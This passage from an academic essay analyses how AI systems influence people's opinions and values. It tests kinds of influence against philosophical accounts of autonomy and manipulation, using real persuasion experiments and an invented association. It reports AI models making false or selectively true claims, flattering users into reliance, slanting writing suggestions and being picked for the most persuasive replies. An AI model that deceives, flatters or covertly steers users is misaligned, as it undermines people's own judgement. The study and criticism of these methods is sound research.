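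Tarsney's conditions could include information about the influence itself. If "all relevant information" covers the transcripts and an explanation of the tuning, Ruth's informed self learns how her ambition developed, and the test resembles Christman's 2009 conditions. It then has the same weakness when the influence has been thorough. Its advantage is that it specifies what information she should have when she decides, in terms an outsider can check.

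### What current rules prohibit

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act prohibits some forms of manipulation. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, quote the text that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023, which covers "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". Under that text, the ban applies only if the technique has the aim or effect of distorting behaviour by "appreciably impairing the person's ability to make an informed decision", and the resulting decision causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. The EU kept these elements in the Act it adopted in 2024.

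The article combines elements of several theories. Its ban on subliminal techniques matches the strictest form of the bypassing view, and its ban on deceptive techniques matches trickery accounts. Its test of whether a technique impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, and so leads to a decision they would not otherwise have made, resembles Tarsney's standard, though the Act, unlike Tarsney, also requires harm. Nothing in the article corresponds closely to Klenk's indifference account.

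The word "purposefully" raises the problem of intention again. According to *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), it implies that regulators would need absolute proof of a manipulative purpose, which would exclude systems that mislead people without anyone planning it. Under the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, however, the prohibition can apply to a system that has learned manipulative techniques, for instance from its training data, without anyone intending it to. The guidelines do not bind the courts, so the question remains open.

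Franklin, Tomei and Gorman had a different objection, that the draft protected people's behaviour but not their preferences. An AI could change what someone wants now and affect what she does only years later, when it would be hard to connect the two. They proposed extending the prohibition to systems that purposefully and materially distort people's preferences. The adopted text still refers to behaviour. It would apply to an AI that tricked Ruth into signing a ruinous contract, but if an AI gradually changed what she cared about, the text would not apply until she made a harmful decision as a result.

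The companies' own rules are broader in this respect. In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic tells its Claude models not to use techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or otherwise bypass a person's rational agency. The models may appeal to emotion only if the appeal is accurate and relevant, and they should treat an influence they would not be comfortable disclosing as a sign that something has gone wrong. These rules mainly follow the bypassing view, but they add a test for hidden influence and a condition on emotions close to Noggle's. Because they restrict techniques regardless of what those techniques change, they apply to values as much as to purchases. Their weak point is the one Gorin identified, since an AI could select accurate and relevant arguments purely for their effect.

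The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, included a rule against steering users in pursuit of the model's own agenda. Its examples of steering include psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts and selective emphasis. These examples fit the hidden-influence and trickery accounts, and the rule is broad enough to cover influence on users' values. But because the rule refers to an agenda, it seems to require intention. Ruth's assistant had no evident agenda, only tuning that favoured long conversations, and the rule doesn't settle whether that counts as one.

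Neither company document gives users a right they could enforce in court, and the EU's prohibition requires significant harm. If the association's AI had steered all twelve members towards ecology by hidden means, the other members would have lost twelve units of heritage funding. A regulator would probably not consider that significant harm, so any rule against such steering would have to come from the agreement.

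## Kinds of AI influence and how each fares under the tests

Members of the association who want their agreement to limit the AI's influence on them have to decide which methods to limit. The AI could give a member accurate evidence, or claims that are false or one-sided. It could suggest wording while she writes, flatter her until she relies on it, choose what she sees in a feed, or take away something she used to have. Researchers have tried several of these methods on thousands of people, and the methods fare quite differently under the three tests.

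### Opinions and deep values

Most of the experiments measure opinions on issues. In a typical design, a participant rates her agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talks to an AI for about ten minutes, and rates the statement again. If her support for a housing policy rises from 40 to 50, she may have learned that the policy costs less than she thought, without any change in her values.

Such results cannot show that AI changes the values that organise a person's life, which are the subject of Christman's 2009 conditions. They can't rule it out either, since ten minutes is very little compared with Ruth's eight months of evenings. But they are directly relevant to the association's recount, which counts supporters of each cause, because supporting ecology is an opinion on an issue. A member who came to support ecology after one conversation counts as much as one whose whole outlook has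 changed, so how long an effect lasts matters as much as its size.

### Accurate argument and evidence

An AI that argues honestly can ask why someone holds a view and respond to those particular reasons. The best-known experiment of this kind concerns conspiracy theories, which many psychologists had thought resistant to evidence. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked people who believed a conspiracy theory to describe it and the evidence for it. Some then discussed it with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo for three rounds, while a control group talked to the model about something unrelated. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% among those who discussed it, and the reduction was still there two months later. Their belief in other conspiracy theories fell too. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker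 rated 99.2% of the model's claims true, 0.8% misleading and none false.

Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the journal has since issued an expression of concern about the study, after the researchers themselves found inconsistencies in their dataset. Phelan, writing for the journal's publisher, explains that the published analysis applied the screening criteria inconsistently and that a code-merging error added extraneous rows to the data. The corrected data that Costello and colleagues released in September 2026 cover 748 people in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second. The accompanying summary still reports a reduction of about 20% that lasted two months. The reanalysis is the researchers' own, but they have published the data and code, so others can check it.

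Later work supports the main finding. *Just the facts* varied the conversations in eight ways with 1,297 participants, and the effect survived most of the changes. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested theories about events that had only just happened. According to New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, the researchers recruited a total of 1,514 American adults who held conspiratorial beliefs about the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 or the killing of Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Participants talked to the chatbot, read a sheet of fifteen facts, or chatted with an AI about cats and dogs. The chatbot reduced belief even though the authorities still knew little about the events.

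The evidence suggests that people persuaded by AI are not simply deferring to a machine they take to be objective. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that the conversations reduced belief in conspiracy theories even when participants thought they were talking to a human. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), from a separate research group, concluded that chatbots persuade people despite seeming to be AI, not because of it. This matters for the tests because a person who only defers has not acquired a view that could be her own.

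Elster would call the change learning, because the participants had the same options as before and knew more. The change also lasted two months, as one would expect from learning. It passes Christman's test in most cases, since someone who discovers that she dropped a theory because a chatbot had good answers to her evidence has little reason to repudiate her new view. Nor were the conversations manipulative according to most theories of manipulation. By Tarsney's standard they were the opposite of deceptive, because they brought people closer to what they would believe if they were well informed. Klenk's account is harder to satisfy, since the researchers wanted to reduce belief and may have used evidence only because it works.

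A factual conversation may also change an attitude that is closer to a value. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, a study supported by the Anti-Defamation League, found that such dialogues weakened belief in the theories and also led participants to view Jews more favourably. The League is an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, so it has an interest in the result. But it is plausible that hostility to a group sometimes rests on beliefs about what the group has done, and weakens when those beliefs go. In those cases, the person would probably not want the hostility back.

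### False and selective claims

This method doesn't require the evidence to be true. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments in which 76,977 UK adults talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers told the model which side to argue and compared participants' opinions with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Opinion moved by an average of 9.4 points out of 100 across conditions. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

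Of eight instructions on how to persuade, telling the model to supply information worked best, raising its persuasive effect by 27% over a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to the participant's moral outlook did worse than the plain instruction. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point, which should ease some of the fear about AI that exploits personal profiles.

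Accuracy suffered, however. Automated fact-checks, which agreed well with professional fact-checkers on a sample, rated 81% of all claims accurate. But when the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The average conversation contained between five and six claims, 16% of them inaccurate, or about one inaccurate claim per conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instruction would move opinion by 15.9 points and make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, or six or seven inaccurate claims.

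The false claims do not seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was not significantly more persuasive. They also tested a method much like that of the invented AI that sends members whichever message converts most people. At each turn a model wrote at least twelve possible replies, and a second model picked the one it predicted would change the participant's opinion most. On open-source models this added 2.3 points of persuasion and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points, though nobody had asked for more false claims. An operator who did this would be excused under theories that require an intention to deceive, but not under Klenk's.

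Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked each of 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a model argue either for it or against it. Fact-checks rated about nine in ten of these theories false. In the first study, which used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against, a difference too small to be reliable. The ordinary GPT-4o produced similar shifts, and about 23% of its claims in favour of conspiracies were false. Changes of 40 points or more were more common among people who heard the case against, so the truth may have had an advantage with some people, though not on average.

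A simple instruction to argue only with accurate claims changed this. GPT-4o still lowered belief by 11 points when it argued against a theory, but raised it by only 4.6 when it argued in favour. It failed to support the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to. Among newer models, GPT-5.2 argued for the conspiracy in only about a fifth of the conversations where it was instructed to, while Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 did so in 88% to 97%.

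Most of the claims behind the remaining 4.6 points were true. Costello and colleagues call this *paltering*, the use of true statements to mislead. Even without the instruction, the quarter of pro-conspiracy conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief by about 11 points. A rule against false statements would therefore stop only some of the influence.

The same experiments come closer than any others to testing Christman's question on real people. Participants who had heard the case for a conspiracy then learned that the model had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. In the first study, their belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. On average, then, people did not keep the belief once they knew how they had acquired it. But the debriefing told them they had been misled and also gave them new counter-evidence, so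 the results do not show which of the two changed their minds. Researchers could separate the effects by telling some participants only that the model had instructions to persuade them, and giving others only the counter-evidence.

Until the debriefing, participants had little reason to be suspicious. In the first study, those who heard the case for a conspiracy rated the model's arguments higher than those who heard the case against, and their trust in AI rose more. When all four studies are pooled, those who heard the case against gave the higher ratings. People therefore do not reliably prefer to be misled, but participants could not have recognized the deception from how they rated the arguments.

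A value that rests on false claims will usually fail Christman's test, and most theories of manipulation condemn the influence that produced it. Selective claims are harder to judge. Suppose the AI truthfully tells a heritage supporter that three of the last ten chapel repairs failed within five years, without mentioning that the other seven are sound. Jones and Bergen (2024) define manipulation much as Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum do, and concede in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* that selective use of facts may leave no bright line between manipulation and rational persuasion. Under Christman's test, if the supporter hears about the seven sound chapels and still thinks the money should go elsewhere, the view is her own, whatever the AI intended by leaving them out.

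Elster's test normally doesn't apply to persuasion, which leaves a person's options unchanged. But people adapt their preferences to what they believe they can have. If the AI convinces a member that restoration is hopeless when it isn't, she may stop caring about old buildings to escape the frustration. Her preference has then adapted as the fox's did, even though her options are the same. Because the obstacle exists only in her beliefs, learning the truth may be enough to bring the old concern back.

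### Accurate argument beyond human skill

Accurate evidence easily passed the tests when the persuader was no better than a well-read friend, but it is less clear that it should pass when the persuader outperforms any human. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders of increasing skill, using 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included elite debaters, all of whom had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition and four of whom were world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. There were also canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

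| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion they produced (points out of 100) | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The coaching let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. They improved slightly, but the improvement could have been due to chance. Among participants who had opposed the assigned position, 48% ended up supporting it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. In a fourth study, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation on a neutral topic, talking to an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking to a canvasser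 raised it by about 7 pence.

Speed seems to explain the AI's advantage. The AI wrote about 294 words per message in under a second, and the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and pace, it did no better than the coached debaters. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion very closely, and more closely than the number of accurate claims did. Participants' sense that a partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false.

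The models in this study made some false claims, and some models were much less accurate than the humans. But suppose an AI made 37 claims in 15 minutes, all of them accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three reasons why more claims might persuade better, though their data do not show which is right. Each claim may add a little support. More claims may make it more likely that the person hears the one argument that matters to her. Or she may take the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong.

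These explanations lead to different verdicts. On the first two, the AI gives the person reasons and she responds to them, as she would if a friend had taken a month to say the same things. If she is persuaded by the number of arguments itself, their quality matters less, and the influence comes closer to bypassing her judgement, even if every sentence is true. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by giving everyone the same strongest argument, varying the number of weak ones around it, and asking people a week later which reasons they remember and still accept.

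People who respond to reasons may still have heard only one side. The participants spoke to a persuader with an assigned position. If an AI can move opinion by about 13 points in favor of ecology, a similar AI could perhaps move it a long way in favor of heritage, and the members' final views would then depend on which AI they talked to. Each member could have good reasons for her new view while the overall result reflected the choice of persuader. Christman's examples of distorted reflection include an education with too few alternatives, and a year of excellent arguments for one cause could resemble such an education.

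However, people already differ greatly in how persuasive they are, and nobody discounts the votes a gifted speaker wins. Being more persuasive than any speaker is a weak reason by itself to treat AI differently, since skill in presenting true reasons is hardly a defect. It matters more that audiences can usually hear the speaker's rivals too, and that a speaker cannot talk privately with every member each evening. An AI avoids these concerns if it presents both cases equally well at a pace the member controls, but not if it argues a single case faster than anyone could check, although members may find it hard to say how fast is too fast.

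The effects also faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants who replied, and the effect of human persuaders had dropped from 7.3 points to a level indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. One conversation therefore has little lasting effect, even with the best persuader tested so far. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations, which people who share an AI would have, would sustain or increase the effect. The follow-up was also not part of the original plan, and the participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers.

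In the conspiracy dialogues, by contrast, the effect lasted for two months with little sign of fading. People may stay persuaded longer when they learn that there is a good answer to their evidence than when they get a general impression that one side has more to say. But this is only a guess, because the studies differ in topic, participants and length of follow-up.

### Suggested wording

A writing assistant can influence people without arguing. It suggests the next few words, the writer accepts some, and she puts her name to something she might not have written on her own. People partly infer what they think from what they have said or done, and once they have stated a position, they may prefer to stay consistent with it.

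The early evidence comes from *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, which Maurice Jakesch and colleagues published in 2023. They asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, that the researchers had set up to favour one answer. Those participants' posts and their responses to a survey afterwards leaned towards that answer.

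Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others followed this up with two preregistered experiments on 2,582 participants, reported in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*. An AI assistant offered slanted completions while people wrote about contested public questions, and their attitudes moved towards its position. Most did not notice the slant or its effect on them. Reading similar suggestions as ordinary text shifted attitudes less than writing with them did, which suggests that the information they contained was not the whole explanation. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not remove the effect. The experiments surveyed people soon after they wrote, so they provide little evidence about how long the shift lasts.

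The failed warnings make Christman's 1991 conditions hard to apply. Someone who knew about the slant and did not resist it would seem to pass. But she may have tried to resist and failed, or wrongly believed she was compensating for it. Christman counts even a hopeless attempt as resistance, so the answer depends on what went on in her mind, which a survey about her attitude does not reveal. The 2009 version is easier to apply, because the association could show the member her text with the suggested words marked and ask whether she still stands by it.

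Theories of manipulation disagree about slanted writing suggestions more than about any other kind of influence except feeds. The writer sees the words but not their slant, so Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's account applies if someone chose the slant deliberately. The trickery account fits less easily, because a suggestion need not state anything false. But the writer may acquire a false belief about where her opinion came from, and that may be enough. Colburn's notion of covert influence fits best, since "I think so because the software offered me that sentence" does not explain a sincere conviction. The adaptation test does not apply, because she could always have typed something else.

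If the association asks members to explain in writing why they support their cause, and a slanted AI helps them draft the explanation, the slant would affect the main evidence of what they value. Members could reduce this risk by writing a first draft without the AI.

### Flattery and growing reliance

Flattery changes how a person sees herself and makes her more willing to come back. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), by Myra Cheng and colleagues, reports two preregistered experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI. Those who talked to a flattering version became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. This agrees with what Sharma and colleagues found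 in users' ratings of Claude, but Cheng and colleagues assigned people to the flattering version at random, so the difference can be attributed to the flattery.

People can be willing to use an AI again without relying on it, and whether reliance makes them easier to influence is less clear than it seems. The conspiracy experiments of Costello and colleagues give mixed evidence. Participants who trusted AI more moved further in whichever direction the model argued, by about 5 points for each standard deviation of trust, but frequent users of AI moved about 4 points less. Experience may teach people to be cautious, or cautious people may find more uses for AI. These correlations cannot show what a year of daily use would do to one person, but they are a reason not to assume that the association's AI has influenced its heaviest users most.

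Christman's test leaves this kind undecided, as it did with Ruth. Adaptation becomes relevant if reliance on the AI replaces other sources of advice. Suppose a member stops asking her sister about difficult decisions because the AI is quicker and kinder. Her sister eventually stops offering advice, and the member then finds that she never much valued her sister's opinion. The member has lost an option, though slowly and partly through her own actions.

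Under Noggle's trickery account, flattery is wrong when someone intends the praise to mislead. But developers who train a model on users' approval may only want users to like the model, so Klenk's account applies more easily.

### Feeds that make people easier to predict

A feed selects what a person sees next by predicting how she will respond. Its predictions also change her, because she can respond only to what it shows her. In 2020 Juan Perdomo and colleagues gave the name *performative prediction* to cases where a prediction influences the thing it predicts. If a company uses a model $m$, people respond to its choices, and so the data $z$ that it will later have to predict come from a distribution $D(m)$ that depends on $m$. With $\ell(z,m)$ for the size of the model's error, its average error is

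$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(m)}\big[\ell(z,m)\big].$$

The model $m$ appears twice in this expression, so the error can be reduced either by understanding people better as they are or by choosing a model that changes them so they are easier to predict.

Suppose that Ines chooses choral music 55% of the time and piano pieces 45%. A service that always predicts choral music is right 55% of the time. If a year of piano recommendations leads her to choose piano 90% of the time, a service that always predicts piano is right 90% of the time. Its accuracy has risen by 35 points, although its model of her is no better. Moritz Hardt and colleagues introduced *performative power* as a measure of how much a company can change people's behavior in this way. It is high where one company controls most of what a population sees, and a small group's shared AI could have a great deal of it.

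Many feeds show whatever a person is most likely to click on right now, and the clickbait this favours may make her later behaviour harder to predict. Where such feeds narrow people's tastes, they do so as a side effect, not because they are designed to make people predictable. Even a system that plans many steps ahead, like Bob's, may do better with users who are unpredictable but easy to please. Companies that sell advertising can make money from predictable users, so they have their own motive to make people predictable. But a well-meaning company would face a similar problem, because it would still have to specify which changes of taste its feed is allowed to cause.

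Experiments on real social media feeds have found mixed effects on political attitudes. Before the 2020 American election, Andrew Guess and colleagues moved a large group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the usual ranked feed to a chronological one. Over three months, this changed what people saw and reduced the time they spent on the platforms, but it did not measurably change their political attitudes. In 2023, Germain Gauthier and colleagues assigned X users to a ranked or chronological feed for seven weeks, and published the results as *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. Turning the ranked feed on moved users' opinions on some current issues in a conservative direction, but turning it off did not move them back.

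That asymmetry could explain the earlier result, since an experiment that only switches a feed off would miss effects that outlast it. The researchers found that the ranked feed had also affected which accounts people followed, and that people kept following the new ones after the feed was switched off. By Elster's sign, a change that doesn't reverse looks more like learning than adaptation. Here it may be neither, because the sign is useful only if the influence has ended, and the new accounts keep supplying the same kind of content.

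Many of the changes in taste that feeds cause are too minor for Christman's 2009 conditions to apply. When the change is large, the person would have to learn what the feed promoted and why, and most people have no way of finding out. Theories of manipulation again differ on whether the influencer must act on purpose. Adaptation is the most useful test when the feed hides alternatives, as Ines's did.

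### Options and arguments that disappear

There is little experimental evidence about what happens to people's values when an AI service removes something, and the usual data are hard to interpret. For example, in August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with a newer model, then restored it for paying users within days after many people complained. Their wants had evidently not adapted in that time. When OpenAI withdrew the model in February 2026, it explained that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. But most users had no access to it by then. Among those who did, presumably some had found the newer models better and others had got used to them. The 0.1% figure does not separate these groups, and only the last might have adapted in Elster's sense.

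An AI can also influence people by leaving out arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies that build persuasive systems could favor one side of a contest by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if everyone has equal access to the systems. GPT-5.2's refusal to promote conspiracy theories is a welcome example. But a model that makes a strong case for ecology and gives heritage only a perfunctory paragraph would leave members with fewer good reasons to choose from. No answer would contain a false statement, and a member who never asked for the heritage case would not notice it was missing.

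Elster's test is the strictest of the three when a member stops wanting options that are no longer available. Such a change can still pass Christman's test, as Stoljar objected. Under theories of manipulation, usually nobody is to blame unless the operator removed the option in order to change people's minds. When arguments are missing, however, Christman's test is stricter than Elster's, because a person's approval doesn't count if they gave it without a reasonable view of the alternatives.

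### Comparing the verdicts

The tests disagree largely because Christman's depends on how the person would respond to her history, the adaptation test depends on the options open to her, and tests for manipulation depend on what the influencer did.

The tests agree most about accurate, two-sided evidence, which nearly all accept, and false claims, which most reject. Experiments have also produced the best evidence on these two kinds of influence. There is less evidence on flattery, feeds and the removal of options, and the tests' verdicts on them depend more on facts about the individual. These influences are also more likely to affect deep values, because they work over months. In the table, "her own" describes the resulting value, and the last column is about the influence.

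| Kind of influence | Christman's test | Adaptation test | Theories of manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate evidence | Usually her own | No objection: she has learned something | Most accept it; Klenk objects if only its effect explains the choice |
| Accurate argument beyond human skill | Her own if she could also weigh a good case for the other side | No objection | Depends on whether reasons or sheer quantity persuaded her |
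| False claims | Usually not her own once she learns the truth | Silent, unless the claims make an option seem out of reach | Most object; those that require intent may excuse the operator |
| Selective true claims | Her own if she keeps the view after hearing what the AI left out | As for false claims | Tarsney objects if they mislead her; the strictest bypassing view does not |
| Suggested wording | Her own if she stands by the text with the suggestions marked | Silent | Hidden-influence view objects to a deliberate slant; trickery view is doubtful |
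| Flattery and reliance | Undecided: flattery may have distorted her reflection | Applies if other advisers drop away | Trickery view objects to deliberate undeserved praise; Klenk objects without needing intent |
| Feeds | Many tastes too minor to test; otherwise depends on her reaction to what the feed promoted | Applies where the feed hides alternatives | Klenk objects if the feed exists to hold attention; others differ over intent |
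| Removal of options | Often her own, because adapting ends the alienation | Not her own if the want shrank to fit | Mostly silent, unless the aim was to change her mind |

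## Whether a badly formed value should change anyone's weight

Suppose the association concludes that some of its twelve new ecology supporters hold a value that is not their own. That does not yet settle how it should divide its money. Neil Levy, in *Autonomy and the Challenges to Liberalism*, a review of the 2005 essay collection of that name, observes that there are at least two philosophical debates about autonomy. One is about when a person's preferences are authentically her own. The other is about how far a state should respect its members' uncoerced preferences. The debates share concepts and classic texts, but an answer in the first is not an answer in the second. To get from one to the other, a heritage supporter needs an argument such as this:

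1. A party's say over the negotiated target has authority because the values it expresses are the party's own.
2. A value that fails the test is not the party's own in that sense.
3. So a value that fails the test gives no ground for reweighting.

The conclusion does not imply that anyone should lose their vote, that the old division is fair, or that a member's old value should count in place of her new one. Those claims need separate reasons.

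### The twelve members, test by test

Suppose twelve members in the invented example moved from heritage to ecology for these reasons. Accurate arguments from the AI, which also put the case for heritage fairly, persuaded five of them. Three believed survey results that the AI had invented. Three stopped caring about restoration after the operator withdrew the AI's planning function to save money. The AI flattered one member for months, but she accepts her new view when she reflects on this history without distortion. Suppose also that the three misled members and the three who adapted would reject their change if they reflected in the same way, and would go back to heritage. No real association could be this certain, but these assumptions show what each rule does when the facts are clear.

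| Rule | Members back with heritage | Heritage | Growth | Ecology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No screening | 0 | 38 | 30 | 32 |
| Screen for adaptation | 3 | 41 | 30 | 29 |
| Screen for manipulation | 4 | 42 | 30 | 28 |
| Christman's test | 6 | 44 | 30 | 26 |
| All three tests | 7 | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| Freeze the old division | 12 | 50 | 30 | 20 |

The manipulation row again includes the three misled members and the flattered one. It leaves out the three who adapted, because the operator wanted to save money, not to change anyone's mind. Christman's row uses his 2009 conditions, which the flattered member meets.

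The five members who were persuaded by accurate arguments pass all three tests. Freezing the division therefore gives heritage five units a year that would go to ecology under any of the tests. The tests give different results for at most seven members, or seven units out of a hundred.

Applying all three tests together wrongly gives heritage a unit on behalf of the flattered member, who has thought about her history and supports ecology. Screening for manipulation alone makes the same mistake and also counts three members towards a cause they would disown. Since the argument is about whose value it is, a division of 44, 30 and 26 fits it best.

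The differences are small because the association divides its money in proportion to each cause's support. If it funded only its two most popular causes, ecology would lose all its funding under any of the tests, so a dispute about three members would decide whether it got any money.

### Why a party's say has authority

Christman gave something like the first premise as his reason for wanting a theory of autonomy. He wrote in *Autonomy and Personal History* that nearly every judgement about a person's welfare or moral status presumes that her preferences and values are in some sense her own. He thought a theory of autonomy should show when those preferences and values "deserve the centrality that moral and political theories place on them".

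In his 2005 essay on self-knowledge, Christman connects this to political power. Liberals hold that power is legitimate only if the people living under it can endorse it, and many add an *endorsement constraint*, under which a value is valid for a person only if she can endorse it. Christman distinguishes two liberal accounts of why people should take part in collective decisions. In the tradition he traces to Hobbes, people take part to promote their interests, which exist whether or not they recognise them. A person's vote is therefore useful only if it reports her interests correctly. In the tradition he traces to Kant, principles bind people only if they embrace them, and hearing each person speak for herself is part of what makes the result binding. She may often be mistaken about what moves her, but "nevertheless you always get to speak for yourself".

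Both traditions support the first premise, but they treat the three misled members differently. If votes are reports, the association can correct these three without consulting them, as it would correct a faulty meter. If votes have authority because members commit themselves by casting them, nobody else can make the correction. Christman prefers the Kantian tradition and accepts that someone who takes a stand in public debate must answer for it, even if she is wrong about its psychological source. He adds that she takes it provisionally and should listen to reasons against it. On his view, then, anyone who doubts a value should raise the doubt with the person who holds it.

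The two traditions also suit different agreements. Ana and Boris each wanted their bargain over computing time to serve their interests, so a mistaken report of what Ana wants defeats its purpose. The association's members agreed to respect one another's opinions in proportion to their numbers, which is closer to the Kantian view.

A rival to the first premise is that members have an equal say simply because they are members. Elections work this way, since a voter who believed a false leaflet still has a vote like anyone else's. Tying a person's say to her autonomy also seems to imply that, if autonomy comes in degrees, more autonomous people should have more say. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a version of this objection from Richard Arneson, who doubts that something people have in different amounts can explain their equal moral status. One reply is that treating someone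 as autonomous is a stance we take towards her, not a measurement. This protects equality, but it attaches the say to the person rather than to each of her values.

The first premise is therefore too strong, but a weaker version survives. Equal say determines how much each member counts, but not which of her attitudes the recount should record. If a member ticks the wrong box by accident, correcting the form does not reduce her say. By stipulation, the misled and adapted members would see their present support for ecology as roughly this kind of mistake. Support that a person would disown is a poor reason to move money on her behalf. But this reasoning applies only to members who would disown the value, and anyone who thinks it applies to others has to show why.

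For some agreements, even the weaker premise is irrelevant. If a company's weight reflects what it paid, that weight doesn't come from anyone's values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest other bases for weight, such as a veto for copyright holders over copying of their work, or extra weight for the people a harm would affect most directly. If members who live beside the marsh had extra weight because flooding damages their houses, it would not matter how they came to care about marshes.

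### Discounting a value on its holder's own terms

In *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy* (1995), which reprints his 1986 essay on "laundering preferences", the political theorist Robert Goodin defends leaving some preferences out of collective decisions because of their content. A utilitarian who adds up everyone's satisfaction seems obliged to count a sadist's pleasure. The usual answer is to give people rights, which Goodin calls an *output filter* because they block certain outcomes however many people want them. He prefers an *input filter*, which keeps certain preferences out of the sum. Even if a right saves a minority from a humiliating law, a state that counted other people's wish to humiliate them has already shown them disrespect.

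The association could use an output filter or an input filter. An output filter might be a rule that no cause receives less than 15 units. The association could apply this rule without examining anyone's mind, but it would not change this recount, in which every cause gets at least 30. Setting aside badly formed values is an input filter, and it needs a justification that the members concerned could accept.

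Goodin's most useful idea is that a person's other preferences can justify leaving one of her preferences out. One of his grounds is that choices can misrepresent preferences, for example when someone chooses on incomplete information, which describes the three misled members well. Another is a person's meta-preferences, her preferences about what to prefer. Leaving out a desire that she wishes she did not have can respect her more than counting it would. If a member said at the start that she did not want false claims to change her mind, her statement gives the association a reason to set the result aside.

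Goodin also appeals to preferences that people imply but do not state. He borrows the philosopher Gerald Dworkin's example of a driver who knows the risks and refuses to wear a seat belt, although almost everything else he plans to do requires him to stay healthy. Few people dispute that the driver's plans require health, but the association's members disagree about things like whether a love of old churches implies anything about wetlands. Appealing to implied preferences is dangerous for the association because a judge could find whichever ones she liked.

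The most promising of Goodin's grounds is *reciprocal forbearance*. People often give up something they would like to do to others if the others give it up too, and Goodin thinks they can do the same with preferences. When the members make their agreement, none knows whom the AI will influence or in which direction. Each can therefore accept that the association will set aside a value someone tricked her into holding, provided it does the same for everyone else. The rule benefits heritage this year but might benefit ecology next year.

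Goodin acknowledges that reciprocity has a limit, because a majority can be sure it will never need the forbearance of "persistent minorities". Similarly, if the members could see from the start that the AI leaned towards ecology, ecology's supporters would have no selfish reason to accept the rule. The rule is therefore easier to agree on before anyone knows how the AI behaves.

Goodin argues that laundering is milder than ordinary paternalism, since it appeals to what the person herself wants and only disregards her vote rather than forcing her to do anything. He also thinks officials can answer for it afterwards, because people will often come to be grateful. That safeguard is weak where an AI has influence over those people, since Bob, for example, would thank an AI that had turned him into a conspiracy theorist.

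In practice, Goodin proposes something much gentler than discounting votes. Parliaments already restrict insults against their own members, and he would extend this protection to citizens, so that nobody could argue for a law in the chamber by disparaging a race. Representatives could still vote as their constituents wished. He concedes that this may be little more than "a polite fiction", but he thinks gestures matter where dignity is concerned. The association could likewise keep the invented survey out of its debates and the AI's reports while counting every vote as cast. This would be a good minimum, though it would not undo the survey's effect on the three units.

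### What a member can lose

According to the second premise, a value that fails the test is not the party's own. Even if that is right, doubting a value can easily lead to doubting the person who holds it. The association could take away a member's *standing*, which is her right to take part at all. It could let her keep her standing but reduce her *weight*, or it could set aside only the new value.

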